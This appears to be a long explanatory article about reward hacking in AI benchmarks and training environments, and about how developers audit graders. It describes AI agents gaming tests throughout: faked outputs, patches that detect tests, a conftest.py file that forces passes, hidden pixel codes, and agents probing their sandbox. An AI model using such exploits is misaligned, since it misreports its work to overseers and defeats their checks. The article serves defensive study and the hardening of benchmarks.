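The check takes little work, but the designers of some well-known tests seem to have skipped it. One of them, τ-bench, has agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, and the agent should refuse them. The grader counted these tasks as successes if the company's records were unchanged at the end. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports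 that an agent that returned nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time, passed 35 percent. In WebArena, a test of how well agents use websites, some tasks have no answer, and the language model that graded them accepted an empty reply as correct.

### Constant answers

The AI company General Reasoning found many more cases while training Avalon-M1-Mini, a language model whose copies work together in teams. As part of a wider audit during the training run, the company fixed 16 environments in which giving the same answer every time earned much of the score, according to *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026).

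In one environment, the agents had to write a graphics driver, the software that carries out a program's drawing instructions. Part of the grading used shaders, small programs that the driver has to compile, or translate into a form it can run. In the shader-compile cases that the agents could see, 93 percent of the shaders were expected to fail to compile. The agents' three best drivers scored between 0.71 and 0.76. About 80 percent of each score, or roughly 0.6, came from rejecting every shader, while the best legitimate driver scored 0.37 in total.

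The designers probably had good reasons for their choice of cases. A driver should reject faulty shaders, and shaders can be faulty in many ways, so a careful tester may well write far more cases with faulty shaders than with working ones. That does no harm if the driver's author wants it to draw something. Nobody would sell a driver that refuses every shader, because customers would return it.

In another environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program scored 28.74, or 75 percent of the best honest result. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score.

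Trivial answers can also do well when the grader gives partial credit. In a chemistry task, agents had to name the ingredients from which a given molecule could be made, and the grader scored how closely their proposal resembled the true ingredients. A molecule has a lot in common with its ingredients, so an agent that answered with the molecule itself scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

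Some prediction tasks rewarded trivial answers because the grader's zero point was set at too large an error. Suppose agents have to predict house prices, and the grader converts their average error into a score from 0 to 1. If an error of \$100,000 earns 0 and an error of \$20,000 earns 1, an agent that gives the average price for every house and is off by \$40,000 gets 0.75 without using any information about individual houses. General Reasoning fixed this by setting the zero point at the trivial answer's error, which is \$40,000 in this example.

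### Correcting for chance

The graphics task can be repaired without changing any of the shaders. Take 100 cases in the same proportion, so that 93 should fail and 7 should compile. A driver that always fails is right 93 times, which gives it an accuracy of 93 percent. But accuracy lumps together two abilities that a driver needs. Sensitivity is the share of good shaders that it compiles, and specificity is the share of bad shaders that it rejects. Youden's J, one of the measures that General Reasoning adopted for tasks of this kind, combines them:

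$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

The driver that always fails has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its J is zero. The table compares it with three other drivers, including a hypothetical honest one that compiles 5 of the 7 good shaders and rejects 80 of the 93 bad ones.

| Driver | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Sensitivity × specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
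| Always fails | 93% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always compiles | 7% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Honest but imperfect | 85% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Accuracy ranks the honest driver below the one that does nothing, and J reverses the order. J's ranking doesn't depend on the proportion of good and bad shaders. If a driver ignores the shader and accepts it with probability $p$, its sensitivity is $p$ and its specificity is $1-p$, so J is zero for every $p$.

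The last column shows a repair that looks just as sensible but rewards guessing. General Reasoning had an environment in which agents wrote cryptographic software that had to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones. Within each group of inputs, the grader multiplied the pass rate on the valid inputs by the pass rate on the invalid ones. This was evidently meant to defeat constant answers, since a program that always says "valid" gets $1 \times 0 = 0$. A designer who tested only constant answers would therefore have found no problem. But a program that randomly says "valid" with probability $p$ gets $p(1-p)$ on average, which reaches a quarter when it flips a fair coin. Zarov and colleagues simulated such a guesser and calculated that it would have scored about 12,200 points, while a partial but genuine implementation scored 1,500.

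Even J has a weakness when there are few cases, because a guesser's J is zero only on average. With seven good shaders, luck will often move it by 0.2 in either direction. If the grader rounds negative scores up to zero, lucky guesses score above zero and unlucky ones score zero, so the coin-flipper averages about 0.08. More good shaders would reduce that average, and allowing negative scores would bring it back to zero.

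Examiners have long known that a pupil who guesses on a multiple-choice exam with four options gets about a quarter of the questions right, so some exams deduct a third of a mark for each wrong answer. This makes the expected gain from a guess $\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{3} = 0$. The Chicago test didn't have this penalty, though the penalty is one of the few parts of exam design that can be used for machines almost unchanged.

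Impossible requests, like those in τ-bench, need a different correction because doing nothing is the right outcome there. One of General Reasoning's rules is to give credit for the easy cases only in proportion to success on the others. On the airline tasks, this rule would reduce the do-nothing agent's score from 38 percent to zero. An agent that handled every impossible request correctly and half of the rest would drop from 69 percent to 50.

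General Reasoning also wrote automatic tests that submit constant and empty answers and require a score near zero. A team can rerun such tests whenever someone changes the grader. This matters because a fix can create a new loophole, as multiplying the pass rates did.

The choice of worthless answers matters too. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the cleaned records with a summary and a log of its work. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, which they call a self-audit, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) gave the benchmark's grader an empty file with a tidy summary and log. This submission scored 0.648 out of 1. Rejecting empty files wouldn't have solved the problem, because a file of invented records with a matching summary scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. When the team submitted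 the correct records with a summary that contradicted them, the score fell by 0.398.

The grader checked that the records looked right but never compared them with the true ones. So the set of worthless answers should include some that are complete, well formatted and false. The fix was to compare the submitted records with the true ones, using a score that penalizes both missing and extra records, so that invented records score zero.

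It can also help to run a benchmark without the AI model. On the original ComtradeBench, a simple script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while two leading models scored 97.5 each. The software around the models already retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so the models had little left to do.

### Graders that are themselves trained

No rule can determine whether an essay is good or an explanation is helpful, so developers often use a learned grader. One common type is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. Another is a language model used as a judge, for instance to check whether an answer agrees with a reference solution. With a learned grader, the designer has no rules to read through for mistakes.

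Like the learned copy of Doom, such a grader is reliable only near its training data. Write its score for an answer $x$ as

$$\hat{r}(x) = r(x) + e(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the score the answer deserves and $e(x)$ is the grader's error. For an answer unlike any training example, the score could be much too low or much too high, and nobody has checked. Scores that are too low do little damage. But an agent in training is looking for a high $\hat{r}$, and it can get one either through a good answer or through a large error. Its work can therefore drift away from the region where the grader is reliable.

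A person testing a grader will try answers that are wrong, rude or long-winded, because those are the bad answers people write. Hardly anyone would think to check whether the grader gives credit for a colon as the answer to a math problem.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues came across this problem when a training run collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They were training a language model on questions with known answers, and a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the reference answer and replied yes or no. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge regularly marked as correct.

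The researchers then sent ten responses of this kind, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The judges should have rejected all ten every time. Llama 3 70B accepted them 81 percent of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B 67 percent. The leading commercial models at the time accepted fewer, with averages of 15 percent for GPT-4o, 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6 percent for OpenAI's o1, but they also did badly in some cases. On one set of high-school math problems, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space 58 percent of the time. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

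The result is useful because the usual quality checks did not reveal the problem. On 500 ordinary answers, the Qwen judge agreed closely with human graders. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance much as J does, was 0.88 out of a possible 1, so a designer who looked only at that figure would have trusted the judge.

Among Qwen models of different sizes, the two largest were more easily fooled than the medium ones, which combined good judgment with relatively few false acceptances. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts helped the 72-billion-parameter model somewhat, but raised a much smaller model's false acceptance rate from 13 percent to 40 percent.

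Taking the question out of the judge's instructions had a much larger effect in mathematics. When the 72B judge was given only the response and the reference answer, its false acceptance rate on grade-school problems fell from 88 percent to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem and then comparing its own solution with the reference, in which case a strong judge would be easier to fool because it is better at solving problems. This can't be the whole explanation, because on more open-ended questions the rate fell only from 62 percent to 50 percent.

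Zhao and colleagues also fixed a small judge by retraining it. They took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually announces a plan without carrying it out, and labeled these fragments as wrong. After training on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples, the judge accepted the ten worthless responses 0.1 percent of the time on average, and still agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. The ten responses were not among the training fragments but were of the same kind, so the experiment is weaker evidence about other kinds of worthless answers.

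The earlier paper *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. It achieved a win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark in which a language model compares the responses of two other models and picks the better one. Developers already knew that these judges tend to prefer long answers, so the win rate included a correction for length. The correction addressed padding, which students also use in essays, but it did not help against a response that ignored the question.

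Testing a learned grader on random text can give false reassurance. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. It correctly gave random strings very low scores. But when the researchers trained a language model to search for high-scoring nonsense, it found gibberish that nearly always outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question. Such gibberish was evidently too rare to hit by chance but could still be found through training, so an automated attacker is better suited to looking for it.

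A search can also find ways to fool the grader when nobody intended it to. Dharna and colleagues describe a project that searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, using a learned classifier to recognize those answers. The search found prompts so strange that the classifier began to label safe answers as unsafe, so the project's collection of successful attacks filled up with prompts that didn't work. The researchers switched to a judge that compares two responses instead of scoring one, which was harder to fool.

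### Exploits that pass the check

Submitting worthless answers reveals a grader that gives marks for nothing, but not one that gives too many marks for answers with some merit. Those overmarked answers are often fluent and plausible. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports training runs in which a language-model judge graded math solutions. With an ordinary judge, the model being trained ended up submitting gibberish and then empty answers, which the judge approved. Extra training for the judge removed more than nine-tenths of the false approvals. Those that remained were mostly for coherent mathematics containing a mistake. One solution placed an angle of 240 degrees in the wrong quadrant, an error that a tired teacher might also miss.

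A grader that learns from people can also inherit their blind spots. In a 2017 experiment, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Testing the grader with an idle hand would have missed this flaw, because an idle hand would have earned nothing. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

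Plausible labels can mislead a grader in a similar way. In another case that Dharna and colleagues collected, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second identified the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of building a varied collection. In one experiment, the first model began to put comments at the top of simple code, claiming that the puzzle needed unrelated skills such as tree traversal. The second model repeated the claims. The fix was to show the second model the code without the comments. A designer could have found the flaw by attaching an impressive description to trivial code, the same test as pairing invented trade records with a matching summary.

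The NetHack agent that ate a yellow mold and hallucinated the Oracle would also have passed. In *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), the agent's rewards came from two sources. A fixed rule in the game software gave 50 points for standing next to the Oracle. A learned reward model gave smaller rewards for events that a language model, Llama 2, favored, such as a door opening. The researchers showed Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, asked which was better, and trained the reward model to predict its choices.

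The fixed rule was the one that failed, but an agent that did nothing would have earned no points from it, and agents trained on that rule alone never found the trick. With the learned rewards added, the agent learned to survive for the thousands of turns that the trick required. Either reward looked harmless by itself. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", and to catch it a designer has to test the combined reward with a capable agent. The outcome was also surprisingly sensitive to wording. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without much changing the meaning, the new agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle.

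CycleGAN, an image-translation method from 2017, produced an exploit that people couldn't see even when they looked straight at it. In one experiment, it turned aerial photographs into maps and then back into photographs. Training rewarded maps that a second network couldn't tell from real ones, and reconstructed photographs that matched the originals. The designers expected it to learn what buildings and roads look like in both forms. But a map leaves out most of what is in a photograph, so a reconstruction based only on what is visible in the map could never be exact.

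The network got around this by hiding the missing details in the map, as variations in the pixels too faint for anyone to notice. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map had a plain gray patch there, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. People have hidden messages in pictures for centuries, but no mapmaker could paint or read such a signal by eye. A blank map would have scored badly because nothing could be reconstructed from it. A better test would have been to blur the map slightly before translating it back, since a person's drawing of a building survives a little blurring but a faint pixel code probably doesn't.

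OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a learned grader that overrated answers which were good apart from one habit. OpenAI had trained its models for ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of all responses but two-thirds of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared there at nearly 80 times the rate elsewhere.

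OpenAI then compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward scored the answers with those words higher. Playful writing presumably mentions such creatures more often than dull writing does, and the grader had come to treat the mentions themselves as playfulness. Rogero gives a medical example of the same error. Models trained to find pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients.

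Testing the grader with blank or random answers would not have revealed its bias toward goblins. Comparing pairs of answers that differ in a single feature can reveal such a bias, but only if someone already suspects that feature, and few people would have suspected goblins. Users and employees noticed the habit and complained. By then it had spread, because answers that scored well under the Nerdy reward had gone into the training data for later models, which used the word even without Nerdy instructions. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so OpenAI had to release its coding agent with a written instruction to limit mentions of goblins.

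## Using AI systems to search for exploits before training

Submitting worthless answers tests a grader only against tricks that somebody has thought of. Researchers found the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers by training a model to look for it, and designers can search whole environments in a similar way before training begins. They give a task to an AI system (the attacker), tell it to earn the score without doing the task, and fix whatever it exploits.

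Using an AI system to search for exploits is like hiring a former cheat as an inspector. A retired card sharp knows where to look because other card sharps work much as he did. An AI attacker costs less and doesn't tire, so it can try its tricks on thousands of tasks, but it is less likely to look in the right places. Human cheats' skills also change slowly, while a model in training may soon be able to do things that its attacker could not.

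### Scanning for known types of flaw

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark in which coding agents repair real bugs in open-source software. The agent submits a patch, a set of code changes, and the test harness applies it and runs the project's own tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-line file that passes almost every task without repairing anything. The testing software automatically loads any file called conftest.py, and the harness leaves such a file in place if the agent adds one. The file can then make the testing software report a pass for every test.

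To find such weaknesses, Wang and colleagues built an attacker called BenchJack. It first reads the benchmark's code to find out where the score comes from and where the grader handles anything that the agent can change. It then scans the code using a list of eight types of flaw that the researchers drew up from past incidents. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, using only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent under test. Running the exploit lets anyone see whether it gets full marks, whereas a list of suspected flaws would need an expert to check it.

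The eight types concern software, but each has a rough equivalent among people.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share a workspace | Pupils can reach the teacher's mark book |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can find the reference solution | The answer key is in an unlocked drawer |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code that the agent controls | A clerk obeys any instruction written on a form |
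| Prompt injection | The submission contains instructions to a language-model judge | An essay includes a note asking for full marks |
| Weak string matching | The grader looks for particular words | A pupil fills an essay with the expected terms |
| Logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task | An inspector counts fire extinguishers but never tests one |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent can alter | A company audits its own accounts |
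| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need | Every cashier has a key to the safe |

On ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, spread over all eight types. Its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws matters less than how many tasks each one affects, because a single flaw that affects every task is enough to make the scores meaningless. The most common causes of flaws that affected every task were shared workspaces and misplaced trust in the agent's output.

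BenchJack can read a benchmark's entire code, which an agent taking the test usually can't. Its scores therefore show what is possible but don't predict how often agents will cheat.

### Attacker, repairer and solver

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave their attackers much less information. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 received only each task's description and an instruction to look for shortcuts. The tasks came from five benchmarks in which an agent works by typing commands into a terminal. The models found exploits in 323 of the 1,968 tasks, or 16 percent. A language model judged whether each successful session was an exploit or an honest solution, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked 49 of the environments by hand.

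Other counts from overlapping teams are higher. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists 331 exploitable tasks, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives 409 out of 1,860. All three papers report 3,632 exploit sessions, so they probably differ in which tasks they count.

A dishonest contractor would recognize most of these exploits. In 2,243 of the sessions, Bercovich and colleagues found work that passed the tests but contained no real logic, and in 1,071 the agent made up the expected output. A session could fall into both groups. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen sizes. Some attackers installed empty software packages with the right names. Others started a dummy process that looked like the display software, or replaced the program that lists the screen sizes with a script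 that printed the three expected lines.

Blocking one of these tricks would have left the others open, so Zhong and colleagues repeat the search after every repair. The attacker gets up to three tries at a task. If it succeeds, another model, the repairer, changes the grader to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver passes. The cycle ends when the attacker fails all three tries or the budget runs out.

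Without a good solver, a repairer can defeat every attacker by rejecting everything. Something close to this happened in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write programs for graphics chips and are scored on how much faster their programs run than a reference program. To save effort, the researchers checked each repair only against the reference solution. The final grader blocked every attack, but it also rejected every honest program from two leading models until the researchers had it loosened.

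They also let the attacker read the grader's code, although an agent in training wouldn't normally see it. KernelBench calculates the speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by that of the agent's program. On one task, an attacker located the reference program in memory and made it do useless work before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. People also cheat by slowing down a competitor, but none of 49 attempts without access to the code used this strategy, while attackers with access used it twice.

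### Training an attacker against a learned grader

With a learned grader, an attacker has to find weaknesses by producing answers and seeing how they score. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other to find these weaknesses. The attacker learns to write answers that a reward model overrates. The auditor learns to recognize such answers from the reward model's internal activity, and the attacker gets a higher reward when the auditor fails to catch it. Developers then train the model they want to use, and the auditor reduces the reward for any answer that looks like an exploit.

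The method worked well on small models. After ordinary training, Llama 3.1 8B had a sycophancy rate of 68 percent on a test of whether a model sticks to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Training with the auditor gave a rate of 36 percent, close to the 34 percent before any training with rewards. The model was almost as helpful as without the auditor. In coding tasks, the share of gamed solutions fell from 57 to 18 percent. Retraining the reward model on the same attacker's answers helped less, with rates of 43 percent for sycophancy and 32 percent for gamed code.

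An attacker trained only on coding exploits also became 22.5 percent more sycophantic, and an auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped suppress others. These results are encouraging for defending against exploits that nobody has listed, but the experiments covered only sycophancy, padding and the gaming of code tests, all of which researchers already knew about. The auditor also stops learning before the main training begins, so it depends on the attacker having been at least as inventive at finding exploits as the model trained later.

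### What an exploit rate measures

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much a search's outcome depends on the attacker. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had screened for quality. For each task, the attacker saw the bug report, the tests its patch had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which it was not allowed to submit. It could propose up to three patches, and Rajan ran those in which it expressed reasonable confidence.

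Rajan compared each patch that passed the tests with the reference solution, first line by line and then by running both on a set of 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, found exploits in 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4 percent, at a cost of \$1.43. One of its patches checked whether either of two tests was calling it and, if so, behaved differently, much as Volkswagen's cars did when they detected an emissions test. Another applied certain security settings only to the file names that appeared in the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model given the same instructions, found exploits in 57.8 percent of the tasks on average over three runs.

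A bug can have several valid fixes, so a patch that differs from the reference solution isn't always wrong. Counting only differences that appear on inputs described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2 percent for the weaker attacker and 21.8 percent for the stronger one, which is still more than two and a half times as high.

Rajan then repeated the three runs with Sonnet 5.5 without showing it any of the reference solution. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 (31 percent) were correct fixes, including one it had described as a "minimal true fix". The shortest patch that passes the tests is often correct when the bug is small, although some fixes may also have come from the model's training data. An audit that treated every passing patch as an exploit would have wrongly counted these fixes as evidence of flawed tests. With the correct fixes removed, the exploit rate was 32 percent.

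The same 49 sets of tests therefore have an exploit rate of 22, 32 or 58 percent, depending on which model attacks them and how much it can see. Rajan concludes that an exploit rate measures both the tests and the attacker. Zeng and colleagues found a similar spread when three models attacked the same 102 terminal tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attacker | Task description only | With the grader's code |
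|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 99.3% |

An attacker's failure to find anything is even weaker evidence. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, the attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, had no access to the grader's code and could find no more exploits after two rounds of repairs. The repairs reduced the success rate of a stronger model from the same family, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 76 to 20 percent. But Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61 percent of its attempts, the same rate as before the repairs.

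Rajan also had an agent attack the graders of 61 scientific tasks, with an hour for each, and it failed every time. A mechanical test found flaws the agent had missed. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 of the benchmark's tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and submitted them. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations in the table had been replaced with "not a number".

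Designers can partly make up for a weak attacker by giving it more information. Zeng and colleagues moved each grader into a separate workspace, then had GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, attack it. Luna could read the grader's code, and a repairer fixed the exploits it found. Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 69.9 to 12.1 percent. When Opus 5 could also read the code, it still succeeded in 63.1 percent of attempts.

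Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker from the same generation as the model in training will tend to find the same exploits, because their abilities are similar. This seems reasonable at the start of training, but the model may later acquire abilities that the attacker lacks, like the NetHack agent that survived long enough to use a trick its predecessors never reached.

### Lists and open-ended search

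A list of flaw types takes little effort to use, and to apply again whenever someone changes the benchmark. Wang and colleagues turned theirs into 30 yes-or-no questions that a designer can answer without an AI system. Simple programs can check for some flaws, for example by searching a grader's code for a command that runs text as a program. These programs work less well for errors of logic, where every line of code is harmless but the grader checks the wrong thing.

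The list's eight types also come from past incidents that Wang and colleagues reviewed, so their confirmation that the types cover all of those incidents isn't evidence that the list covers future ones. The list's strength is that its types are broad. For example, "Trusting untrusted output" covers the conftest.py trick even if the designer has never heard of that file.

A list of specific exploits can quickly go out of date. Zeng and colleagues gave some attackers a collection of publicly documented exploits. Against the original graders, the collection doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 88 percent. After the researchers moved the graders into separate workspaces, Sol succeeded in 3.9 percent of attempts with the collection and 19.9 percent without it. The move had presumably blocked most of the documented exploits, so attackers with the collection wasted attempts on them.

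Open-ended search adapts to such changes, but what it finds varies from run to run. Rajan's three runs with Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 28, 29 and 28 tasks. Together they found exploits in 35 tasks, so each run missed about a fifth of those. AI attackers also miss exploits that people think of. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, one of the five benchmarks in the original search, the repairs made by Zhong and colleagues reduced the success rate of a stronger model's own attacks from 39 to 17 percent. For exploits that human researchers had proposed, the rate fell only from 50 to 39 percent. Zhong and colleagues write that some of these exploits require creative leaps that agents don't yet make.

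People also miss many exploits. Engineers spent 404 hours revising another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 then found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the revised version. One supposedly general solution was a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

It makes sense to start with the list of known flaws, because finding an unprotected answer key doesn't require an AI attacker. An open-ended search can then look for flaws specific to each task, preferably using attackers from more than one developer and giving them access to the grader's code. Suggestions from people are still worth collecting.

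Designers can test the search by planting exploits and counting how many the attacker finds, much as Jacob and Levitt altered answer sheets to test their method. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) built terminal tasks with planted exploits that software can detect. They use the tasks to measure how often models cheat and whether warnings in the prompt prevent it, but the tasks could also test attackers. Somebody has to think of an exploit before planting it, though, so an attacker that finds every planted exploit might still miss one that nobody has imagined.

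### Estimating what remains unseen

It is possible to estimate how often unknown kinds of exploit will occur without knowing what they are. The method comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Suppose a developer runs a model through 10,000 sessions and sorts the exploits into kinds. Some kinds turn up hundreds of times, and 12 kinds turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next session will show a new kind as

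$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of sessions}} = \frac{12}{10{,}000} = 0.12\%$$

or about one session in 830.

To see why this works, imagine the same sessions in a different order. The last session would have been a surprise only if its kind of exploit appeared nowhere else, and this is true of 12 sessions in 10,000. In mathematical terms, let $p_i$ be the probability that a session shows kind $i$, and assume that sessions are independent and show at most one kind each. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ sessions, its expected value divided by $n$ is

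$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is the chance that one particular session shows kind $i$ and the other $n-1$ don't. The sum is the chance that that session shows something absent from all the others. If a session can show several kinds at once, the rule instead estimates the average number of new kinds per session. As *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains for software tests, that average is an upper limit on the chance of seeing anything new.

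The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds of exploit are missing. Over a million further sessions, 0.12 percent would mean about 1,200 sessions with kinds absent from the original 10,000. Those sessions could all contain the same new kind, or 1,200 different ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the exploits. If the developer used only BenchJack's eight types, each type might soon turn up at least twice, and the estimate would then be zero even if new exploits kept appearing within those types.

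Software testers have used the rule to decide when to stop. In fuzzing, a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to a program to see whether it crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each path through the tested program's code as a species and each input as a captured animal. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library, there were 447 paths that only one input had taken, so about seven in every million further inputs could be expected to take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the estimate had fallen below one in a million. No input had crashed the library. The tester still couldn't say that it had no bugs, but could estimate how unlikely the next input was to reveal one. Böhme notes that the estimate applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

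*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its method calculates an upper limit on the chance of seeing a new kind of failure, and the limit remains valid however often the developer checks it. The paper tests the method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, though few of these may have been exploits. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify that fewer than one session in ten would show a new kind of failure. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, since at most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure at all.

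Such estimates assume that future sessions will resemble past ones. Li and colleagues can account for a difference the developer knows exactly, such as a deliberate choice to test more of the difficult tasks. They write that if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily between sessions, the problem would be hopeless, because past sessions would contain no information about future ones.

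Many fuzzers learn from their results by keeping inputs that reached new code and producing variations on them. Böhme's first study found that the estimates worked reasonably well even for a fuzzer of this type. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the usual estimates were substantially too low, because the chance of discovering a particular error rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing a program that needed to be tested for many times as long.

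Training a model with rewards can make a rare exploit common. Suppose the untrained model uses a certain exploit once in a million sessions. A developer who examines 10,000 sessions has only a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and a Good–Turing estimate that ignores it will be almost exactly right about the untrained model. But in a training run of five million sessions, the exploit would turn up about five times even if the model never changed. If it scores better than honest work, training can then make it the model's usual behavior.

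Using an attacker's sessions for the estimate doesn't solve this problem. An attacker finds rare exploits sooner because it tries to cheat, but the estimate then measures how often the attacker will find something new, and the model in training may behave quite differently. The estimate is most useful for a model that has finished training and will do the same sort of work as in the tests.

Developers who search for exploits beforehand still expect to find more once training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training two language models, describes repeated rounds of attack and cleanup before the main run, followed by regular checks for shortcuts the attacks had missed. Zarov and colleagues also audited their environments in advance, then made 305 fixes during the training run.

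## Finding unlisted exploits during training

General Reasoning had already audited its environments, but it found many flaws only when teams of agents were trying to score points in them. While training Avalon-M1-Mini, the company made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code. Zarov and colleagues describe the model in training as their most thorough auditor, because they first found many kinds of flaw in its sessions rather than by reviewing code.

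People who read an agent's sessions can see what it did, without having to imagine what it might do as they would when reviewing code. The company ran an audit every one to three days, and each covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, too many for people to read. It needed ways to pick out the few worth reading, even when they contained an exploit that wasn't on any list.

### The Avalon-M1 audit

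For every session, the company extracted a record of how the session ended and what the environment returned to the agents, including rewards and errors. It then ran four kinds of checks on these records.

One check looked for violations of invariants, which are rules that should hold in any session. A session should have only one final result, the environment should accept nothing after it, and every reward should be a finite number. An overseer needs to know how a session normally goes to write these rules, but doesn't need to think of specific exploits. Two final results might mean that an agent had found a way to resubmit its work for a better grade, or only that the software had a bug.

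The company also tracked health rates, meaning how often sessions were lost to technical failures. This check, too, requires only an idea of what is normal. Agents can cause crashes that look accidental. In 25 environments, agents ended their own sessions by probing the platform, for instance by trying to kill the program that carried out their commands or by moving system files. Crashes can also distort training. If the software discards crashed sessions, an agent that can trigger a crash can avoid a bad grade. If the software records a zero, training discourages whatever the agent was doing, even if its work was good.

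Only the search for signatures depends on known exploits. A signature is a trace that a particular exploit leaves in the record, such as a command that opens the grader's files, a download from a code-hosting website, or a script that reads all the tests. A program can search every session for signatures, but it will find only the ones someone has specified.

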